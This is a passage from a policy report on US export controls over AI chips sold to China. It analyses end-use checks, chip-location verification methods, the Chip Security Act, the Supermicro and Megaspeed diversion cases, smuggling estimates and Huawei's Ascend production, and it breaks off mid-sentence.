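The auditors also found that BIS specialists chose targets by sorting through millions of shipping records by hand, with spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another five years, and most didn't mention using the official guide to choosing targets. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." Of 157 checks the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked shipping papers or other evidence in the case system. In one case, a company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer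 recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

BIS replied that most American exports fall outside its authority, and that it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in 10 places. The auditors accepted that staff were scarce but argued that this made it more important to choose targets systematically. They are right, since even a few visits can be useful if officers go to the right buildings.

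### Threats and staff

Checks in China and Hong Kong rose almost fourfold between fiscal 2022 and 2023. A policy that BIS announced in October 2022 explains much of the increase. If BIS could not complete a check on an unverified company within 60 days, it could move that company to the Entity List, which cuts off far more trade. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, later told senators that officials had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months. Before that, China's government had not scheduled one for more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*. The inspector general's figures for those years do include some checks, but they cover Hong Kong as well and count every check BIS approved, whether or not a visit followed.

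The threat works because Chinese companies want to keep buying American goods and believe BIS will carry it out. There is now some doubt that it will. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. Warren is a critic of the administration, but additions to the list are public, so her claim is easy to check.

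Her letter also put the Commerce Department's staff losses at roughly 20%. That figure covers the whole department, and BIS has described 2026 as a year of major hiring in enforcement. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that even this would not close the gap in BIS's resources, and it describes the bureau's budget as small and its technology as outdated.

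### The supercomputers of the 1990s

In the late 1990s, members of Congress worried that American high-performance computers were helping China design weapons. The defense act for fiscal 1998 required the Commerce Department to check, after delivery, every computer sent to China and dozens of other countries if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, a speed any modern phone exceeds.

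In September 1998 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), reported that visits could confirm where a computer was but were a poor way to learn how it was used. Experts at American weapons laboratories told the auditors that an owner could easily hide a computer's use, and that the visiting officials had no special training in computers. Examining the computer's internal data was possible but would have been expensive and intrusive.

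In another report, in January 2004, GAO found that Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, and had completed post-shipment verifications on 428 of them, about 6%. Inspectors often did not check whether buyers were following the license conditions, and some buyers did not know them. GAO also found that China restricted access to sites.

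These comparisons are more useful than the 0.007%, because licensed goods are the ones officials have already judged sensitive. They also suggest that more visits would not solve the whole problem. A 1998 supercomputer was a single large machine at a known address, so it was easier to verify than a pallet of chips is now, but inspectors still struggled to find out what it was for.

### The conditions on H200 sales

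To get a license to sell H200s to China, an exporter has to certify that it meets the conditions in BIS's January 2026 rule. It has to collect much of the information for that certification from the Chinese buyer. American officials can check some of this information in the United States, and the rest depends on evidence in China.

| What the exporter certifies | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
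| The chip is below the speed and memory limits | An independent American testing laboratory |
| China's total is no more than half of the American total | The exporter's sales records |
| The sale will not delay American orders | The records of the exporter and the chip factory |
| The chips are not for military or weapons use | The buyer's data centers and contracts |
| The buyer screens its remote users and has listed those in China and seven other countries | The buyer's customer accounts |
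| A buyer that rents out the chips will not let models trained on them reach undisclosed users | The computers of the buyer and its customers |

The model condition is the hardest to audit. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in an ordinary computer file. Someone can copy that file to another building without moving any chips, so an inspector counting servers would find nothing wrong.

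BIS promised in the rule to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But the exporter makes the certifications before the chips leave the United States, and the rule sets no schedule for later reports. It also doesn't require the buyer to list which chips are in which building, although individual licenses may. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centers in a separate program, which lets approved operators import chips without a license for each shipment.

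*BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises exporters to consider asking buyers for periodic certifications that no forbidden user has had access to the chips. It also warns that recent enforcement cases show a buyer's word is not enough when other facts suggest otherwise. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that anyone can reliably verify end use inside China, because chips can move after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies makes it hard to define a purely commercial user.

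Checking on chips is a little easier when they are concentrated in a few companies and sites. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu alone account for about 30% of the chips in the license approvals made public in November. Companies usually install thousands of chips like these at one site, so inspectors could count a large share in relatively few visits. Officials would need the chips' serial numbers, which they could record while the H200s pass through the United States for testing.

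### Ways to look without sending an officer

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. Exporters or independent auditors could carry out much of the work, though BIS would first have to set up a system for accrediting the auditors. The ratings below are the researchers' judgments, not results of trials.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
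|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Sellers can forge papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, and staged sites |
| Video from fixed cameras or a guided walk | Medium | Faked footage |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Needs a register of chips and owners |
| Location from signal delay | High | Works only when the chip is running and connected |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Stop working once the sale is done |

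Checking documents is the cheapest method, but it can track a chip only as long as the sellers are honest. An exporter isn't liable if a reseller later diverts the chips, unless the exporter knew or had good reason to suspect that this would happen. The researchers therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American firms are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

An inspector on site can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 5% of the chips at a data center are missing, the chance that 59 chips picked at random from the official list are all present is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 would expose the gap about 95% of the time, whether the site has 2,000 chips or 200,000. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same confidence. Making sure that each chip is real is harder. In the Supermicro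 case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set out dummy servers with copied serial numbers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines run.

Auditors can also inspect a site by video, without travelling there. In one version, employees carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go and which rack to open. Unexpected instructions make it harder to play a recording, though AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Another suggestion is to use cameras that sign their footage cryptographically.

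With random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and tell the owners to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had resold a chip would struggle to produce it. The disruption should be small because data centers already replace failed chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

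A smuggler with advance arrangements might still get a chip back before the deadline, since Shenzhen is about four hours from Kuala Lumpur by air. But the smuggler would have to take the chip out of a working server and get it past two customs services, and repeated requests would soon make that expensive. BIS would need secure storage and trained staff at US embassies, so the researchers suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

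Customer checks cover the buyer, not the chip's location. Exporters would search company filings for hidden owners and ask whether the order makes sense for the buyer's business. Auditors could also examine how cloud companies allocate computing power to their customers.

### Measuring distance by delay

The last method estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Each modern AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip takes.

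Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 100 × *t* kilometers away. Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 300 kilometers of the server. Sanya, on China's southern island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least about 20 milliseconds. The chip therefore cannot be in Sanya or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

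A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Johor on a busy network or an indirect cable route. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't by itself show that a chip has gone to China. It can still help in deciding where to send inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats could use private fiber lines to make a distant chip reply faster. This would fool a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in glass, which a private cable cannot exceed. A radio or laser link through air could carry signals faster, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 kilometers for each millisecond of reply time, which would still place the Johor chip within 450 kilometers of Singapore. A more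 serious attack would be to take over the landmark server, or to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine next to the landmark.

Precision matters most near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Replies are slowed by the time the chip takes to compute its signature and by the signal's detours through the network. Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations could locate chips to within a few hundred miles, which is precise enough for Malaysia or the Gulf but not for northern Vietnam.

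It also does little for H200s that the United States has licensed for China. Those chips are allowed to be in the country, so the concern is who has them. A measurement accurate to a few hundred miles cannot show whether a chip is at Alibaba or in a military laboratory in the same city.

The cost of verifying chip locations is low enough that it is not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

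### Where the software and the law stand

Nvidia has built location software that uses this kind of delay measurement and can indicate the country where a chip is operating. Installation is optional, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. Tang and Tran reported in February that the software appeared to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy, belongs to the earlier Hopper generation, so the software did not cover it. Researchers have already made a basic version work on the H100, another Hopper chip, so the limit isn't physical.

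The Chip Security Act could make tracking compulsory. Eight House members introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be location software or periodic on-site audits. An advocacy group's page, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a remote "kill switch" or a system that disables chips outside a permitted area.

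That flexibility could leave the law much weaker than its supporters expect. If Commerce settled for periodic audits, the result would be a larger version of the present system. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer admits to having no legal background, objects that predictable inspections let a company move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. That is a danger for nuclear inspectors, who look for things that should not be there. Chip inspectors in Malaysia mostly check that the expected chips are present, so a warning would instead give a cheat time to borrow chips or build dummies. Surprise inspections would help against both kinds of cheating.

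In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has since described Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but his account is consistent with Nvidia having already built similar software.

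Supporters have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense act. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished in July, listed it among three chip bills due to go into the Senate's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip measures for the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and negotiators had not released the final text of the defense act, so it was unclear whether it would be included, and with what deadlines.

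Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both became law, the main purpose of tracking Blackwells would be to find those that had gone to China from other countries.

All these tools depend on a supplier who can make demands. A new rule would leave out most of the Nvidia chips China already has, unless their owners agreed to install the software or resold them in a way the law covers. If American companies stopped all sales to China, there would be no new licenses to attach conditions to, and a Chinese company would have little to lose by refusing a visit. These tools already can't reach China's domestic chips, which ChinaTalk estimates provide about a third of the country's computing. BIS has no delivery addresses for Huawei processors, and the US government can't query them remotely.

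## What have diversion cases shown about chips that were meant to go unseen?

Nearly everything the public knows about smuggled AI chips comes from criminal cases and journalists. Both give details that trade statistics lack, such as who placed an order, which company posed as the buyer and how many servers went missing. Researchers also start from these cases when they estimate undetected smuggling. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the fullest public list of cases.

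### Supermicro

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors say that most of the servers then went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

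Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. He notes that $2.5 billion of these servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the orders with the country's data centers would have had reason to doubt that the servers were staying there.

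Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that the conspirators produced false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough space. They also allege that the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replica servers for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

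The December inspection was a post-shipment verification, and an officer who only counted machines and compared serial numbers might have rated it favorable. The evidence prosecutors describe comes from other sources, mainly surveillance video of the replicas being prepared and messages among the defendants.

According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, the alleged scheme began about five months after Liaw rejoined the board in December 2023 and 22 months before the indictment made it public. During that time Supermicro ran an internal investigation prompted by an unrelated matter, an auditor's resignation. The investigators reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had evaded the controls. A second internal investigation ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known of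 the alleged scheme.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Some of the diverted servers went to Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide this. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

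Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

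### Operation Gatekeeper and the Thailand case

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025, the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China (2026) notes that the policy news overshadowed the arrests. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October. The department says that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Federal agents arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to break export control laws and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods.

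The court papers are unusually exact because investigators could trace the payments. On January 15, 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, The Wire China found. That is about $23,000 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips.

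Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China, about a quarter of the number implied by the announced dollar value. Dollar figures in announcements are a poor measure of what China gained because they can include failed orders and seized shipments.

In the Thailand case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national and two Americans, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, in March 2026. They allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a notice from a Maryland center that shares information among police forces. The case gives officials information about a route that the Supermicro defendants allegedly also used, but it adds little to any count of China's chips because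 the purchase was only attempted.

Chinese business records have also revealed purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes tax invoices for about 300 servers that Sharetronic, a Chinese company, sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. At eight chips each, the servers hold about 2,400 chips, more than Epoch AI counts for Hao Global. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so companies there have less reason to disguise invoices than people who get the chips out of other countries. The invoices don't show how the servers entered China.

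### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company, founded in 2023, that installs Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rents them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Such rentals have generally been legal. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its monitoring, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

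Journalists made the quantities public. In December 2025 Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to calculate that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, the newest generation, according to a summary by the Thai news outlet Thairath. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found servers holding about 86,000 chips.

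Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips and had 86,000 on its premises. The other 50,000, or 37% of its imports, were somewhere else and were worth about $1.7 billion at the average price. The gap has several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses, waiting for space and power | The serial numbers that Nvidia found there |
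| The chips arrived after Nvidia's count | Delivery dates |
| The customs total is too high, for example because servers that moved between Malaysia and Indonesia appear twice | The individual customs entries |
| Megaspeed sold or moved the chips to somewhere they were allowed to be | Invoices, and import records in the other country |
| The chips went to China | The same serial numbers turning up there |

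After visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia "counted every one." Megaspeed denies smuggling. Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

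Many of the chips could plausibly have been in storage, because new data centers often wait for power. But AI chips lose value quickly, and few companies would leave $1.7 billion of them in boxes. Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses. Grunewald also reports that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but that two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia published its warehouse count and someone else checked the serial numbers, that would settle most of the matter. Even so, as the replicas in the Supermicro case suggest, a late count would not prove that the chips had been there all along.

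The stock count covers only what Megaspeed imported itself. The December indictment alleges that Shao's companies ordered Supermicro servers on Megaspeed's behalf and sent them to China. Chips that moved this way may not be among the 136,000, so Megaspeed could have taken part in smuggling even if it can account for every chip it imported. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Megaspeed has links to a data center campus in China that houses smuggled Nvidia chips, and that a company controlled by Alice Huang reportedly owns some of them.

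Megaspeed's internal records give a better idea of its customers than customs data can. Reuters reviewed records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, and Alibaba's Singapore unit appeared often, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total includes deposits, loans and contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. The records suggest that renting was a large part of the business, which is consistent with an innocent explanation for at least some of the hardware. As of December 8, 2026, prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed.

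### What Nvidia knew and said

For most of this period, Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Jensen Huang reportedly told Congress this in March 2025, the same month Singapore arrested several people for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips. On December 1, 2026, lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. Afterwards, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had gone to China. In his prepared remarks, Huang still said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. A week later, prosecutors published their allegation that it had.

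Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, so its claim to have no evidence of diversion was somewhat plausible. But a lack of evidence means little if nobody has looked hard, and Nvidia loses sales when it finds a smuggler among its customers.

By mid-2025 Nvidia also had specific warnings about Megaspeed. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Yet Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting it on a block list, according to a New York Times report cited by Deutscher. Both accounts may be true if Nvidia put Megaspeed on the block list before the June decision or let existing orders go through.

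Nvidia also has a stake in the result of its count of Megaspeed's chips. That doesn't show the count was wrong, but an independent audit would be much stronger evidence.

### From known cases to a total

Known cases account for only part of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two models, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale inside China. It excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and processors that TSMC made for Huawei through intermediaries.

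The diversion model begins with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for about 111,000, because many of the chips in both cases were powerful Blackwells. Ten smaller cases, the smallest involving a college student with six chips, make up the remaining 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that somewhere between none and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips did. It also assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

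- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 is about 106,000.
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 is about 55,000.
- Everything else: about 30,000.
- The sum is about 191,000, and 80% of that is about 153,000 H100e.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The estimated total depends heavily on this rate.

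| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 20% | 765,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

These results are close to those of Epoch AI's full simulation, whose diversion model gives a middle value of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Lowering the detection rate from 25% to 20% adds 153,000 H100e, which equals the total for all known cases after the reductions.

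Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for large operations with company accounts and regular suppliers. It is less convincing for small groups that move a few servers at a time, and the list of cases contains few of those.

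Dividing by a fixed detection rate of 25% means that every additional 10,000 H100e that investigators confirm raises the estimated total by 40,000. But a big new case may equally mean that investigators have become better at finding smugglers, in which case the rate should rise too and the total might hardly change. The Information reported in 2026 that Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald attributes the claim to two people who know her. This is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list, although it may overlap with the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases. If it is true and mostly new, either the total is much higher than 660,000 or journalists and officials have now seen well over a quarter of the trade.

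The resale model starts from the number of Chinese sellers, so it doesn't need a detection rate. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers were active that year and that each sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of the trade goes through sellers that reporters could find and that companies arrange to bring in the rest for themselves. Including those chips raises the total in this example to about 146,000.

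This model has its own weak point, the number of chips per seller, whose highest value is about 60 times its lowest. Reporters spoke to only a minority of the sellers, and sellers may exaggerate their stock, or several may offer the same chips. The model's middle estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The overlap between Epoch AI's two models is less reassuring than Epoch AI suggests. It offers some support, since the smuggling estimate from Chinese sellers could have disagreed with the one from export cases. But if the known cases total 153,000 H100e, the resale range fits any detection rate from about 7% to 67%, which is almost as wide as the range Epoch AI started with.

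### Three estimates with a common ancestor

Two earlier estimates are in the same region. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e runs through 2025. Epoch AI compared the figures year by year:

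| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly figures are middle values of wide ranges, so they don't add up exactly.

Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it assumes a newer mix of chips. It puts Blackwells at about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, citing the Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times investigation that found them widely available in China. With Epoch AI's figure for computing power per chip, ChinaTalk's total would be about 538,000 H100e, closing about two-fifths of the gap in computing power.

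The agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method and uses its ranges for the number of sellers and the chips each one sold. All three also rely on mostly the same newspaper investigations. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three share the error. Epoch AI's list of export cases is the most independent part, but it requires a guess about how much smuggling is detected.

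Other evidence narrows the range only slightly. The shipments C4ADS traced are too few to affect it, and some of the servers behind the gap in Malaysia's trade with China may already be in the case list. The upper end of Epoch AI's range looks unlikely because it would bring China's total stock to about 3 million H100e, a level already doubtful given estimates of chip ownership.

### How late the cases arrive

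The public announcement came 14 months after the first alleged exports in the Gatekeeper case and about 22 months after them in the Supermicro case. At the growth rate that Epoch AI found, world AI computing expands roughly ninefold in 22 months, so a shipment that was significant in May 2024 made up a much smaller share of the total by the time prosecutors described it.

The buyers also had time to use the chips before the indictment, which came ten months after $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those servers would hold the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, so the owners could have finished several before the public knew about the servers. Even if prosecutors convict the smugglers, they can't recover the chips from China.

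Governments learn of diversion sooner than the public. Commerce was investigating Megaspeed in 2024, more than a year before Bloomberg published its count, and officials may know of cases that are still secret. But the investigators were examining past orders and payments. When BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the company had been importing for about two years.

The delay also probably makes the 2025 smuggling figure too low. When Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026, investigators had had up to two years to uncover shipments from early 2024 but only a few months for those from late 2025, so they had probably found a smaller share of the later ones. If the delays stay the same, many cases involving chips smuggled in 2026 will become public in 2027 and 2028.

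## What do foreign machines, memory and foundries show about chips made in China?

When a Chinese factory makes a chip for a Chinese customer, the sale may leave no record abroad, unlike the original sale of a smuggled Nvidia chip. Outsiders therefore estimate China's output of AI chips from what its chipmakers had to buy from other countries. The factories run largely on American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and Huawei has built much of its Ascend line of AI chips with Korean memory and Taiwanese processors.

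Most estimates focus on Huawei. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with 470,000 chips, but these are much slower and add only about 70,000 H100e.

### From machines to finished chips

The calculation starts with lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern on silicon wafers. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so they make their best chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times.

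Suppose that one DUV machine can make 100,000 exposures a month and that each wafer needs 30. The machine supports about 3,300 finished wafers a month, and 14 machines support about 47,000. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the same 14 machines support only 35,000. An observer who knows exactly how many machines a factory received could still overestimate its output by a third, because the factory doesn't publish how many exposures each wafer needs.

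The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. SMIC also makes phone processors on those lines, so outsiders have to guess how many of the wafers become Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

A 910C contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, each about 665 square millimeters. Roughly 80 of these dies fit on a standard wafer, but many will have defects. As an illustration, Epoch AI takes a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip and assumes that 70% of those chips work. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. A 910C die is 4.85 times as large as the phone chip, so 0.7 to the power of 4.85, or about 18%, would work.

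Suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of its forecast capacity for 2026, to make the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in a year | 10,000 × 12 | 120,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | × 80 | 9.6 million |
| Working dies | × 18% | 1.7 million |
| Pairs of dies | ÷ 2 | 860,000 |
| Finished chips | × 80% | 690,000 |

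The answer depends heavily on the 18% yield. If it were 30%, the same wafers would produce about 1.15 million chips. Huawei probably used smaller dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to raise yield. About 140 of these 400-square-millimeter dies fit on a wafer, and under the same assumptions 35% would work. That gives about 50 good dies per wafer, compared with 14 for the 910C.

### What memory does to the total

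Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips, or 200,000 after packaging losses. Without HBM from other sources, output in the example would fall from 690,000 chips to 200,000, and SMIC could not raise it by adding wafers or improving its yield.

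High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also easier to count than Chinese wafers, because few companies make it and Chinese firms bought most of their foreign supply in a short time. BIS announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in that last month. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

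Epoch AI treats this stockpile like a bank balance:

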